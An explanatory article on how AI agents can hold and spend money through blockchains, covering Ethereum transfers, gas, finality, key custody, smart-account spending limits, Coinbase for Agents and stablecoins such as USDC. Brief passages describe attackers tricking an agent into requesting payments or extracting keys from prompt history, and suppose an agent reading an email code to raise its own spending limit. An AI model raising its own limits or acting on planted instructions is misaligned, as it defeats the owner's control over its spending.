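# Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts as Payment and Contracting Systems for Software

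## How a blockchain moves money without an account application

A cryptocurrency is digital money that its holders send to one another over a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep by following common rules for adding entries. Bitcoin was the first to work at scale. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published its design in 2008 and started the network in January 2009. Bitcoin does little besides transfers. Ethereum, which opened in 2015, also lets anyone put programs on its ledger. These programs, called smart contracts, can hold money and pay it out according to the rules in their code. Both networks are permissionless, meaning that anyone who follows the technical rules can take part without applying or getting approval. The rules do not distinguish people from software, so trading scripts and AI agents can use these networks too. An AI agent is a program built on an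 AI model that plans and takes actions with tools.

A program cannot open a bank account because it is not a legal person. A human or a company has to apply, sign the bank's terms and answer for what the program does with the money. The bank's procedures also depend on having a named customer. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, explains in *Anchoring trust in money* (2026) that banks and similar firms take on customers, run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on their identity, watch transactions for suspicious activity, and can stop or reverse a payment.

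On a public blockchain the program needs a key pair. Software picks a very large random number, the private key, and uses it to compute a matching public key and then an address, the public identifier that holds a balance on the ledger. This takes a fraction of a second and works offline, because no registry hands out addresses. Anyone can then send money to the address, but only a holder of the private key can send it on. Keeping that key safe is a separate problem. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how the two fields meet, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) see promise for payments by agents in avoiding the "human-ownership model" of ordinary finance, and in low fees. They also write that crypto has little traction in payments so far, and that its supporters have shown such payments are feasible but haven't shown quantitatively that they are better than the centralized alternatives.

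### One transfer, from signature to ledger

To pay someone 1 ether, Ethereum's own currency, a program writes a short message called a transaction. It contains the recipient's address, the amount, limits on the fee, and a counter (the nonce) that numbers the sender's transactions. The program then signs the transaction by combining it with the sender's private key in a calculation that produces a signature. Anyone can check this signature against the sender's address, and if someone changes even one digit of the amount, it no longer matches.

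Nobody can feasibly forge that signature without the key, but this security depends on mathematical assumptions that may not always hold. Powerful enough quantum computers could undermine it, according to International Business Times' *Bitcoin's Quantum Computing Threat Is Back in Focus* (2026). EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026) reports that Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, expects that AI-aided mathematics could make attacks possible with ordinary computers as soon as 2027 or 2028. The target date for Ethereum's replacement cryptography is mid-2028.

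The program sends the signed transaction to any computer on the network, which passes it to others. Ethereum's developer documentation, in *Transactions*, describes the next steps. The transaction joins a pool of pending ones until a validator picks it. Validators are computers whose owners have locked up ether as a security deposit. Every 12 seconds the protocol selects one of them to propose a block, which is an ordered batch of transactions. The others check that each signature matches its address, that the balance covers the amount and the fee, and that the nonce is the next number in the sender's sequence. The nonce prevents a recipient from collecting twice by resubmitting the same signed payment. If a sender signs two rival payments with the same nonce, only one gets onto the ledger.

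Every computer that follows the chain then makes the same change to its own copy of the ledger. The sender's balance falls, the recipient's rises, and the sender's nonce goes up by one. No step in the process checks whether a human controls the account. The documentation describes ordinary accounts as "managed by a human" only in the sense that they usually are.

### Gas

Computation on a shared ledger uses up everyone's resources, so the sender pays a fee, known as gas. The protocol meters it in units, a certain number for each operation, and a plain transfer of ether takes 21,000. The price per unit has two parts: a base fee that the protocol sets, and a tip that the sender offers the validator for prompt treatment. Prices come in gwei, billionths of an ether. The documentation's *Gas and fees* works through a case with a base fee of 10 gwei and a tip of 2:

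21,000 × (10 + 2) = 252,000 gwei = 0.000252 ether

Sending 1 ether costs the sender 1.000252 ether. The recipient gets 1, the validator keeps the tip of 0.000042, and the protocol destroys the remaining 0.00021.

A fixed formula adjusts the base fee to demand. Each block has a gas limit, currently 60 million units, and a target of half that. If a block exceeds the target, the base fee for the next block rises in proportion to the excess, up to 12.5% for a full block. An empty block lowers it by 12.5%. Six full blocks in a row, or 72 seconds, are enough to double the base fee. A sender can set a maximum, and the transaction waits while the base fee is above it. If a transaction to a smart contract runs out of gas halfway, the network undoes its effects but the sender still pays the fee, so software that retries automatically can pay for each failed attempt.

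Ethereum fees are now small in dollar terms. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026), a guide for developers, uses April 2026's average gas price of 0.5 gwei and an ether price of about $2,350. At those prices, transferring ether costs 2.5 cents, transferring another token costs 7.6 cents, and placing a new token program on the ledger costs $1.41. *Transaction Costs and Speed in the Ethereum Ecosystem* (Ambrosia and Mizrach, 2026) reports a median fee of 1.2 cents for the first quarter of 2026, down from $3.79 two years earlier. The mean is higher because a minority of transactions, such as elaborate contract calls, cost far more than a simple transfer. YCharts' *Ethereum Average Transaction Fee* (2026) puts it at 19 cents for 28 February.

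### When a transfer becomes final

A new block can still be removed from the ledger. If two versions of the recent chain compete, because of a network delay or an attack, validators abandon one of them, and its transactions usually go back to the pool. Finality is the point after which this can no longer happen. According to Ben Edgington, who coordinates work on speeding up finality at Ethereum, validators there currently vote in rounds of 32 slots, each 12 seconds long. Votes representing two-thirds of all locked-up ether must first "justify" a checkpoint and then, in the following round, finalize it. Finality therefore takes at least 2 × 32 × 12 = 768 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A typical transaction also waits half a round for the next checkpoint, which brings the average to 16 minutes.

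Locked-up ether backs the guarantee. Attackers would need to control at least a third of it to finalize a conflicting history, and the protocol would then destroy at least that much, which is almost 13 million ether by Edgington's figure, or about $30 billion at $2,350 each. Bitcoin has no equivalent guarantee. It runs on proof of work, in which computers compete at a costly calculation for the right to add a block, and someone with enough computing power could always rebuild the chain from an earlier point. A recipient of bitcoin therefore counts the blocks added after the payment and decides when an attack has become too expensive to worry about.

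Recipients on Ethereum often make the same kind of judgment, because 16 minutes is a long time to wait for a small payment. Exchanges usually credit a deposit after a set number of blocks. Circle, the company behind the dollar token USDC, moves it between blockchains in about 15 minutes if the sender waits for finality, or in about 20 seconds if the sender pays a fee, with a cap on the total in transit. The Ethereum Foundation's *Fast Confirmation Rule* describes a more principled shortcut. Software measures how many votes already support a block and can tell in roughly 13 seconds that the block will stay, provided that messages cross the network in under 8 seconds and that honest validators hold at least 75% of the locked-up ether. That is enough for a purchase of a few cents, though a seller can still wait for finality when the sum is large.

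### Layer 2 networks

Ethereum processed about 26 transactions a second in early 2026. Most activity has moved to layer 2s, cheaper networks that record their results on a base blockchain. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* puts their share of Ethereum's transactions at about 95%. A layer 2 executes transactions on its own computers, compresses the data of many together, and posts the package to Ethereum, so its users split the cost of one posting. Since an upgrade in March 2024, layer 2s have posted these packages in "blobs", a separate kind of data space with its own price. Blobs are cheap because Ethereum's computers store them only temporarily and never execute their contents.

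*Are Ethereum L2 fees getting cheaper over time?* (Seidl, 2026) reports that the fee on the median layer 2 fell from 20 cents in February 2024 to 1.9 cents in April, just after blobs arrived. It was down to 0.04 cents in March 2026 but had risen to 0.11 cents by September. Some networks charge much less. *Which Ethereum L2 has the lowest fees?* (Seidl, 2026) gives a monthly median of 0.003 cents for OP Mainnet. The fee on Base, the layer 2 that the exchange company Coinbase developed, has two parts, one for the gas that the transfer uses on Base and one for posting to Ethereum. Base's documentation gives a minimum base fee of 0.005 gwei, about a hundredth of the price on Ethereum in April.

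The table compares two of these layer 2s with Ethereum and with Solana, a separate blockchain built for speed. The fees are medians from Ambrosia and Mizrach. Solana's time to finality comes from Everstake (2026), a company that runs validators for paying customers.

| Network | Median fee, early 2024 | Median fee, early 2026 | Time to finality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $3.79 | $0.012 | 13 to 19 minutes |
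| Base (layer 2) | $0.15 | $0.0016 | Ethereum's, after posting |
| Arbitrum (layer 2) | $0.13 | $0.0022 | Ethereum's, after posting |
| Solana | $0.0007 | $0.0005 | about 13 seconds |

Layer 2s feel much faster than the last column suggests. Ambrosia and Mizrach cite a 2024 measurement of 1.7 seconds for a simple transaction on Arbitrum, but that can only be the network's own acknowledgement, and anyone who relies on it is trusting the layer 2's operator until Ethereum has finalized the data. Many layer 2s, including Arbitrum, also presume that the results they post are correct and give anyone seven days to challenge them. Someone who withdraws money to Ethereum by the standard route has to wait those seven days, but the delay doesn't affect a shop that takes payment on Arbitrum and spends the money there. Other layer 2s attach a mathematical proof to each batch, which removes the need for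 a challenge period but requires more computation.

Fees on Ethereum itself may fall further because its next upgrade, Glamsterdam, should make it safe to raise the gas limit from 60 million to around 200 million. Developers have scheduled a trial on a test network for 15 December 2026 but have not set a date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

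### What "permissionless" covers

The word "permissionless" covers the freedom to hold an address, submit a transaction and deploy a program, and these freedoms are not equally secure.

Holding an address is close to unconditional. Nobody grants it, so nobody can refuse it.

Submitting a transaction on Ethereum requires gas, a fee paid in ether. An address that holds only dollar tokens cannot send them until it receives some ether or another party pays the gas, which newer wallets can arrange. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* acknowledges that the protocol currently has limited means of forcing a transaction into a block if the party building the block leaves it out. A later upgrade should let several validators require the next block to include it. For now, another validator gets a chance to include the transaction 12 seconds later, so a lasting exclusion would require nearly all validators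 to refuse it.

Deploying a program is an ordinary transaction with the recipient field empty and the code in the data field. Nobody reviews the code. The protocol caps each transaction at about 16.8 million units of gas, so at April's prices even the largest possible deployment would cost around $20.

Under BIS's definition of a public permissionless network, anyone can also validate transactions. On Ethereum, validating has traditionally required locking up 32 ether, about $75,000 at the same price, but no application.

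Private permissioned networks use similar technology without these freedoms. They admit only approved institutions, and the validators' identities are known. Project Agorá, a prototype for cross-border payments, brings together eight central banks and more than 40 regulated firms. A program could act on such a network only through a member that had agreed to take responsibility for it, so it would be in about the same position as with a bank. BIS thinks this design suits regulated finance better because identity checks can be built in from the start, but concedes that restricted access can produce "walled gardens" with less competition. Its preference is unsurprising, since the central banks that own it run the system that public blockchains bypass, but it describes the trade-off fairly.

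### Public transfers without names

An Ethereum address is a 20-byte number, and nothing on the ledger ties it to a name. Anyone can look up what an address holds, everything it has received and where it sent the money. A bank, by contrast, knows its customers' names and keeps their payments from public view.

This is pseudonymity, which is weaker than anonymity. A single payment that links an address to a person, such as an order with a delivery address, exposes all the other payments of that address. A program can create a new address for every sale for free, but if it later gathers the proceeds in one place, those transfers are public too. Services that pool and shuffle many people's funds can make payments harder to trace, as BIS notes, and so can moving money from one blockchain to another. A seller dealing with an unknown address can therefore verify that the buyer has the money without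 knowing whom to sue if there is a dispute.

### Why confirmed transfers stay confirmed

A bank can reverse a payment because it keeps the ledger. It debits one customer, credits another, and relies on contracts and courts if either objects. On a public blockchain, only a valid transaction can move a balance, and a transaction from an ordinary address must be signed with that address's private key. Even a victim who can prove fraud cannot force a refund, because validators would reject one that the recipient had not signed. BIS counts the lack of a central authority to resolve errors or reverse transactions among the weaknesses of public blockchains. Allen and colleagues list irreversibility as a characteristic feature of cryptocurrencies, alongside accounts without registration. Both follow from the absence of a central authority, since an office that could undo payments would have to hear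 complaints, weigh evidence and establish who the parties are.

A basic transfer cannot be reversed, but the money can sometimes be returned or frozen by other means. The recipient can send it back. The parties can pay through a smart contract that holds the money and returns it under conditions they agreed on beforehand. Companies that issue tokens can build in the ability to freeze them. The people who run a network's computers can also agree to change its rules, as most of Ethereum's did in 2016 to recover money taken in a very large theft. That change took weeks of public argument and split the network in two, so changing the rules is not a realistic remedy when a program pays the wrong address.

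## How a program holds money: keys, wallets and spending limits

A blockchain address is the result of a calculation on a private key, so anyone who makes a key also has an address. On Bitcoin and Ethereum the key *d* is a whole number between 1 and about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷. Both networks use the same elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them, and the same starting point *G*. The public key is

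Q = dG

which means *G* added to itself *d* times. Repeated doubling gets there in a few hundred steps, but no published method gets from *Q* back to *d* in a practical time on today's computers. Ethereum then hashes *Q*, scrambling it into a number of fixed length, and the last 20 bytes are the address.

The security of a private key *d* depends on picking it at random. If a program generates its keys from a 32-bit seed, it can produce only about 4.3 billion different keys, and a thief with ordinary hardware can try them all.

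The program then has to keep the private key *d* secret without losing it. These aims conflict, because every backup is another copy that could be stolen. The program also has to be careful about what it signs, because the network accepts any valid signature, including one the program made because of a bug or because someone tricked it.

### A plain key on the server

The simplest wallet is a private key stored in a file on the program's own server. Anyone who can read the file can spend everything in the account. Ethereum has no procedure for cancelling an ordinary account's key, so an owner who suspects a leak can only try to move the money before the thief does.

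Seizing the server stops the program but doesn't freeze the money. Whoever has the disk may be able to read the key, and anyone with a backup of the key can still spend. If there is no backup and nobody can read the disk, the balance stays on the ledger permanently. If the operator abandons the program and the server keeps running, the program keeps its full spending power.

AI agents make this arrangement riskier because they read text from strangers and keep records of what they read. Base's documentation warns that any system with access to an agent's prompt history could extract a key from it. Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains, write that agents often need their users' private keys, which gives attackers a reason to target the agents. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, the model controls private keys directly or has permission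 to sign, according to Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*, a survey of agents that handle money.

The usual remedy is a separate service that signs on request. With the managed wallet in Base's documentation, the agent logs in with a code sent by email, and the key never enters the text that the model reads. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a version in which a user grants an agent temporary permission to sign for a wallet and can revoke it early. A separate signing service prevents an attacker from copying the key. But an attacker who can get the agent to request a payment doesn't need the key, so the service also needs rules about what to sign.

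### A key split among several parties

Two parties can control an address without either of them ever having the whole key. Suppose the agent's server picks a secret number *d₁* and the owner's phone picks *d₂*. Each multiplies *G* by its own number and shares only the result. Then

Q = d₁G + d₂G

is the public key for *d₁ + d₂*, a number that exists nowhere. To sign, the devices exchange several messages and end up with one ordinary signature, so the network can't tell that anyone split the key. This technique is multi-party computation. A multisignature account achieves something similar in the open: it has several complete keys, and the ledger's own rules demand, say, signatures from two of three.

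With two key shares, both holders must agree to every payment, so either can stop one. But if either share is lost, the money can't be spent. Many setups therefore use three shares, any two of which can sign. If the agent's server, its owner and a wallet company each hold one, police who seize the server can't spend the money, and the owner and the company can move it to a new address. If the company closes, the owner and the server can do the same.

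The protection is only as good as the checks the parties make before signing. A company that automatically signs whatever the server requests protects against a stolen share, but it will also sign for an agent that someone has tricked.

### A key in secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that shields a program and its data from the rest of the machine, and even from the machine's owner. Allen and colleagues explain that it can also produce a certificate showing that a particular program produced a particular output. A wallet program running inside one can create a key, never let it out, and refuse to sign payments above a limit. Outsiders can use the certificate to check that this program is the one running.

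Anyone who can instruct or replace the program that holds the key can then spend the money. The machine's owner can't read the key but can shut the machine down. If the hardware fails and the program hasn't made an encrypted copy of the key for another machine, the money is inaccessible.

Protected processors are less secure against seizure than their design suggests, because someone who has the machine can attack it physically. TEE.fail, an attack published in 2025, extracted keys from protected Intel and AMD processors by tapping the connection to the memory. Some wallets combine this hardware with a split key, so that breaking into one machine is not enough to steal the key. Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, which launched in February 2026, do this, according to Eco, which sells stablecoin software.

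### Smart accounts

In the arrangements so far, the rules about spending sit outside the blockchain, and the network checks only a signature. A smart account's address belongs to a smart contract, whose code determines which payments are valid. The code can require two signatures for large payments, limit one key to small payments, or let a group of trusted people replace a lost key after a waiting period. An ordinary Ethereum account has none of these controls. Alchemy, which sells tools to blockchain developers, points out that one key controls such an account and losing the key means losing the account.

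Buterin, Weiss and colleagues (2021), in *EIP-4337*, proposed the standard for such accounts that developers now call ERC-4337. A payment goes through these steps:

1. The agent signs a request, the "user operation", which names the account and the action.
2. It sends the request to a separate pool, where programs called bundlers collect such requests.
3. A bundler simulates the request to check that it will pay its fee, packs it together with others into one ordinary transaction, and pays the gas.
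4. That transaction calls a shared contract, the entry point, which runs the account's own validation code.
5. If the code accepts the signature, the entry point carries out the action and repays the bundler from the account's money. A sponsor, or "paymaster", can cover the fee instead if the agent holds no ether.

The standard bars validation code from reading the current time, because the result might change between the bundler's simulation and inclusion in a block. Wallets therefore typically check a daily spending limit in the last step, where a refused payment still costs gas.

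These accounts originally required a new address. *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) proposed letting an existing address adopt smart-account code, and the change went live on Ethereum on 7 May 2025, according to the audit firm Zealynx. The owner signs an authorization that names a contract, and the network writes a 23-byte pointer to that contract into the account. After that, any call to the address runs the contract's code. The basic charge is 46,000 gas, about five cents at April 2026 prices. The owner can then issue sub-keys with limited powers, such as spending up to 1% of the balance per day or interacting with a single application.

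The adopted code has unrestricted access to the account, so a badly written contract can let an attacker take nearly everything. The original key also keeps full control, so anyone who steals it can ignore every limit in the code. *EIP-7851* (Guo and Consigny, 2024), a draft that Ethereum has not adopted, would let the account's code permanently disable the original key. However, some token contracts check signatures themselves and would still accept that key's signature as permission to withdraw tokens. An owner who wants real limits should keep the original key offline and give the agent only a sub-key, or open a new ERC-4337 account that never had a key with full control.

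If someone seizes the agent's server, they get the sub-key and can spend within its limits until the owner revokes the key. If the company that wrote the wallet software closes, the contract stays on the ledger and any bundler can submit requests to it. If the owner disappears, nobody can change the rules, and the agent can spend its allowance until the money runs out.

### An agent with 50 dollars a day

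Suppose a smart account on Base holds $1,000 in USDC, Circle's dollar token. The owner keeps the master key offline. The agent's key can only transfer USDC, up to $50 in any 24 hours, to five recipients: a cloud host, two data sellers, a translation service and a freelance designer. The agent has already spent $20 today when it attempts one of the following.

| Attempted transaction | Result |
|---|---|
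| $30 to a data seller for a report | Accepted, total $50 |
| $31 to the cloud host | Rejected, total would be $51 |
| $1 to an address not on the list | Rejected |
| Permission for another contract to withdraw USDC later | Rejected, not a transfer |
| A change to the limit or the list | Rejected, needs the master key |
| $30 to the designer for work that never arrives | Accepted |
| $30 to a data seller whose own key a thief has stolen | Accepted |
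| $30 to the cloud host for a server that will send out scams | Accepted |

The three harmful payments at the bottom pass because the code checks amounts and addresses but has no information about whether an invoice is genuine or what the agent will do with a server.

Token approvals are easy to overlook when writing an account's spending rules. An Ethereum token holder can approve another address to withdraw tokens later, and many trading applications depend on this. An approval moves no money, so a rule that only adds up outgoing payments counts it as zero and allows it. The later withdrawal goes through the token's contract without running the account's code, so the account's rules can't block it. The safe rule is to list the functions the agent may call and refuse all others.

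The choice of recipients also matters, because money sent to a trading contract or to the agent's deposit address at an exchange can go on from there to anyone. If the daily limit resets at midnight, the agent can spend $50 at 23:59 and another $50 two minutes later. The dollar limit also doesn't cover gas, though on Base it would take a very large number of failed attempts to waste much.

A thief who gets the agent's key but controls none of the five recipients can't take any money directly. If a recipient is dishonest, the account could lose $50 a day and be empty in 20 days. A weekly cap of $100 would extend that to ten weeks and give the owner more time to notice.

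Circle offers nearly the same controls for its agent wallets. The user can cap spending per transaction, day, week and month, and can list the permitted recipients and contracts. The user confirms each change with a code that Circle sends by email. An agent that can read that mailbox could confirm an increase in its own limit, so the mailbox needs as much protection as a master key.

### An account at a company: Coinbase for Agents

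In a custodial account the company holds the keys, and the customer has a balance in the company's books. Coinbase for Agents, which launched on 11 June 2026, lets customers give an AI model partial control of such an account. According to *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (Riley, 2026), users connect an existing Coinbase account to an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT. Users can ask the assistant for one recommendation or let it run a strategy on its own.

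The product gives an agent a portfolio inside the Coinbase account of a human customer who has passed the exchange's identity checks, though Coinbase describes this as giving the agent "its own financial account". Coinbase's documentation makes the customer solely responsible for reviewing and authorizing what the agent does.

At launch, a customer's main safeguard was to give the agent an isolated portfolio with only a small sum in it. Coinbase promised exact rules on trade size and spending "soon", and released them five months later, on 11 November. *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that customers can now cap each trade and the total over a rolling 24 hours. They can also set a loss threshold that stops the agent from trading until they turn it back on. Reports differ on whether customers can choose which products an agent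 may trade. Bulusu (2026), in *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading*, treats this as part of the November update, but EconoTimes wrote six days later that it was still to come.

Coinbase enforces the limits on its own servers, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't switch them off. They have gaps, though, which Coinbase's documentation sets out:

- If the customer sets no limit, orders have no cap.
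- Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it, so a market order can end up costing more than the limit.
- The limits don't apply to closing a position or to converting one currency into another.
- Isolated portfolios work only for ordinary crypto trading. An agent that trades US futures needs access to the customer's default portfolio.

The agent can't withdraw money except to pay for data through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web requests. Each payment is limited to 5 USDC and can go only to providers that Coinbase has selected. According to the documentation, telling the agent to stay within a research budget doesn't make the servers enforce that limit. The ban on withdrawals also doesn't prevent losses from trading. Coinbase offers more than 900 trading pairs, and an attacker who controls an agent could have it buy a thinly traded token at an inflated price from the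 attacker's own account.

Whether a customer must approve each order depends on how the assistant is connected to Coinbase. Coinbase's official ChatGPT plugin, announced on 17 November, requires the customer to approve every order, but a separate connection allows automated trading without that step. When Coinbase tested that kind of connection, Claude asked for confirmation in the chat before placing an order, while ChatGPT placed it immediately. The connection didn't require Claude to ask, so customers shouldn't rely on it as a safeguard. Mao and colleagues would class an agent that trades freely within set limits, with only periodic human review, as "delegated", the third of their four levels of autonomy.

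The custodial arrangement is the easiest of these to stop. The customer can revoke the connection in the account's security settings, but deleting the agent's local files or clearing the chat doesn't revoke it. Coinbase can block the account, and a court can order it to. Someone who seizes the computer running the agent may get credentials that let them trade within the limits, but they can't withdraw the balance. The customer's money remains at Coinbase, and the customer can still log in. The risk is that Coinbase locks the customer out or goes bankrupt, since the customer has no private key that gives access to the money.

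### What a quantum computer would change

Splitting a private key or locking it in hardware would not protect it from a quantum computer large enough to calculate the private key *d* from the public key *Q*. An Ethereum address gives some protection at first because it reveals only a hash of *Q*. That protection ends with the first outgoing transaction, because anyone can work out *Q* from the signature. An agent that makes daily payments from an ordinary account has therefore had its public key exposed since the first payment.

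*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that in the week of 30 November 2026, US officials urged a faster switch to new cryptography because of unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Because the discoveries are unpublished, wallet owners can't check whether or how much they weaken elliptic-curve signatures.

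The same week, Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain problems involving structured lattices, the mathematics behind several quantum-resistant schemes. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break ML-DSA, the US standard for lattice signatures and one of the likely replacements for current signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises continuing the switch. Because a blockchain can take years to change its rules, the prospect of a stronger attack is a reason for it to support more than one kind of signature.

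OpenZeppelin's *Account Abstraction* notes that a smart account's code can use methods other than Ethereum's standard signature, so these accounts could adopt quantum-resistant signatures before Ethereum's mid-2028 target. The obstacle is size, since an ordinary Ethereum signature takes 65 bytes and the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420. At 16 gas per byte, including the ML-DSA signature in a transaction uses about 39,000 gas, nearly twice as much as a plain transfer, and checking it uses more. Hash-based signatures avoid the lattices that ML-DSA relies on, but the smallest in the US standard take 7,856 bytes. An address that adopted its code through EIP-7702 would also need something like Guo and Consigny's proposal to stop an attacker from using the old key.

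Bitcoin has no smart accounts of this kind, so its network's rules would have to change. BIP-360, a draft proposal, would add an address type that keeps public keys off the ledger until the owner spends, but would not add a quantum-resistant signature.

On either network, moving money to a new kind of address requires a signature from the old key. Coinbase can sign for its customers, and an owner with a backup of the key can sign for an agent. If the key is lost, the money stays at the old address, where anyone who later calculates the key could take it.

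## Stablecoins: dollars that software can send

A program that rents a server owes dollars, because cloud hosts charge in dollars. Its budget is usually in dollars too. Suppose an owner gives an agent $1,000 to cover bills of $50 a day for 20 days, and the agent holds the money in ether. If ether falls 15% before the first payment, the money runs out three days early. If ether rises, the owner profits from a bet unrelated to the agent's job.

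Spending limits are also simpler in dollars. A limit of 50 USDC is a fixed number that a smart account can compare with each payment. To enforce a $50 limit on ether payments, the account needs ether's current dollar price. That price isn't on the ledger, so the account would have to trust an oracle, a service that supplies outside facts to smart contracts.

Most programs therefore pay in stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value. According to BIS, 99.4% by value of the stablecoins backed by ordinary money and securities are pegged to the dollar. The two largest are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. On the ledger, a stablecoin is a smart contract with a list of addresses and balances. To send 5 USDC, a program signs an instruction to the contract, which subtracts 5 from one balance and adds 5 to another. The dollars backing the token are held in banks and securities,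 not in the contract, and the token's value depends on the issuer's promise to pay them out.

### One dollar, from bank to blockchain and back

Circle creates and redeems USDC only for customers with a Circle Mint account, typically exchanges, banks, trading firms and wallet providers. The table shows what happens to one dollar of a large wire transfer from an exchange.

| Step | Needs a bank? | Identity check? |
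|---|---|---|
| The exchange wires the dollar to Circle | Yes | Yes, by Circle |
| Circle issues 1 USDC to the exchange | No | Already done |
| A customer buys the USDC and withdraws it to a private address | Only to pay the exchange | Yes, by the exchange |
| The customer pays an agent for a translation | No | No |
| The agent pays a data seller | No | No |
| The data seller sells the USDC at an exchange for bank money | Yes | Yes, by the exchange |
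| The exchange redeems it with Circle, which destroys the token | Yes | Yes, by Circle |

Steps that involve a bank take as long as the bank transfer. Circle's *How minting works* lists times of the same business day for a domestic wire that arrives before the cutoff and one to three business days for an international wire. Some bank networks take seconds. Redemptions usually reach the customer's bank on the next business day.

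In the middle rows of the table, USDC moves between addresses while the dollars backing it stay in Circle's reserves. It can change hands any number of times, at any hour and on any day. A program can keep earning USDC and spending it with sellers who accept it indefinitely. It needs someone with a bank account only when a bill has to be paid in ordinary money.

The program's legal claim on the dollar is weak, however. Circle's *USDC Terms*, which apply outside the European Economic Area, transfer the right to redeem to each new holder along with the token, but holders can use that right only if they are eligible for a Mint account and open one. Holders also declare that they are at least 18 and not under sanctions. A program can't truthfully declare its age to be at least 18, so the terms only make sense if a person or company is responsible for it. The token contract doesn't check age,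 so the payment goes through even if that declaration is false.

### The reserves

Circle keeps the reserves in accounts separate from its own money. The table gives the two big issuers' holdings in the third quarter of 2025, in billions of dollars. *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (Aronoff, Calabia and colleagues, 2026) took the figures from accountants' reports on each company.

| Asset | Circle | Tether |
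|---|---|---|
| Overnight and other short loans against US government debt (repos) | 43 | 21 |
| Treasury bills | 24 | 113 |
| Bank deposits | 11 | 6 |
| Bitcoin | – | 10 |
| Other | – | 18 |

Tether takes more risk with its reserves. In December 2025, nearly 24% of them were in corporate bonds, gold, bitcoin, secured loans and other investments, according to *Stablecoins and (Non)Crypto Shocks* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics.

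If an issuer holds exactly one dollar of assets per token, any fall in the value of those assets leaves it owing more than it has. Short-term assets limit this risk. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, a three-month Treasury bill loses about 0.25% of its value, while a ten-year bond loses around 8%. Repos add some protection. For example, Circle lends $100 overnight against government debt worth about $102. If the borrower fails to repay, Circle can sell the debt, and it loses money only if the price has dropped by more than the extra $2.

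An issuer has to convert even good assets into bank money before it can pay anyone. Circle can pay small redemptions from its deposits, but for large ones it has to sell Treasury bills, usually to a securities dealer, and the sale takes a day to settle. Aronoff and colleagues' main warning is that dealers may be unable to buy fast enough if many holders try to redeem during a panic in the Treasury market. An issuer with sound assets could still pay late or sell at a loss.

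Circle keeps the interest on the reserves that back USDC. It earned $658 million on them in the third quarter of 2026, with an average of $73.3 billion of USDC in circulation, according to EconoTimes' *Circle Reports 8% Rise in Average USDC Circulation to $73.3 Billion* (2026). That is about 3.6% a year, so an agent that keeps $1,000 in USDC all year gives up roughly $36. This hardly matters for a small working balance, but it is a reason not to use USDC for savings.

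### Why the market price can leave one dollar

Most holders never deal with Circle. They buy and sell USDC on exchanges, where supply and demand set the price, and trading firms with Mint accounts keep that price near a dollar. If USDC trades at 99 cents, one of these firms can buy a million tokens for $990,000, redeem them for $1 million and keep $10,000 before fees. Its buying pushes the price back up. If USDC trades at $1.01, the firm can get new tokens from Circle for a dollar each and sell them.

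This works only while the firms have cash to trade with, the banks are open and everyone expects Circle to pay. When one of these conditions fails, the price can drift from one dollar, and a holder without a Mint account has to sell at the market price.

Letting every holder redeem directly would remove most of the discount, and the European Union requires it. But Aronoff and colleagues warn that it also makes a run more likely, because if everyone can get a full dollar, everyone has a reason to redeem first when doubts arise. A market price that falls in a panic discourages some holders from selling, but those who need their money immediately must sell at a loss.

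### USDC in March 2023

On Friday, 10 March 2023, US regulators took over Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies. Circle then disclosed that it had $3.3 billion there, about 8% of USDC's roughly $40 billion in reserves. Nearly all of that $3.3 billion was above the deposit insurance limit. USDC fell as low as 87 cents.

That was less than the tokens would have been worth if Circle had lost the whole deposit. MIT Digital Currency Initiative's *1:1 Redemptions for Some, Not All* does the sum:

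($40 billion − $3.3 billion) / $40 billion = $0.9175

A price of 87 cents implied a loss of $5.2 billion, so sellers either feared further trouble or wanted their money at almost any price. Trading firms would normally have closed the gap by trading on it for profit, but they couldn't wire dollars in and out over the weekend. On Sunday the US government said it would protect all the bank's depositors, and the price recovered.

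Circle redeemed at least $2 billion of USDC during the crisis, presumably at a full dollar each. An agent that had to sell 1,000 USDC on an exchange at the lowest point would have received $870. Waiting would have avoided the loss, but nobody could be sure of that on the Saturday.

After the failure, Circle moved most of its cash to the largest banks. The fund that holds most of its reserves went from no repos to more than 90% repos, and the share is still 69%. Liberty Street Economics describes this as exchanging interest-rate risk for counterparty risk, the risk that a borrower doesn't repay. By the end of 2025, 77% of the fund's repos went through a clearing house, and the final borrowers were often hedge funds. The reserves are less exposed to the failure of a small bank than in 2023, but they still depend on the financial system that stablecoins are supposed to bypass.

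### Stablecoins backed by crypto

A project called MakerDAO launched DAI in 2017 as an attempt to make a dollar token without a bank. A user locks ether in a smart contract and borrows newly created DAI against it. If the contract requires collateral worth 150% of the loan, $1,500 of ether supports up to 1,000 DAI. Repaying the DAI, plus a fee, releases the ether. If the ether falls to $1,400, the contract can auction it for DAI and destroy the DAI it receives, so that every remaining DAI still has more than a dollar of assets behind it.

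Nobody checks who is borrowing DAI, so a program can create these dollar tokens by itself, which it can't do with USDC. But it must already own ether worth more than the DAI it creates.

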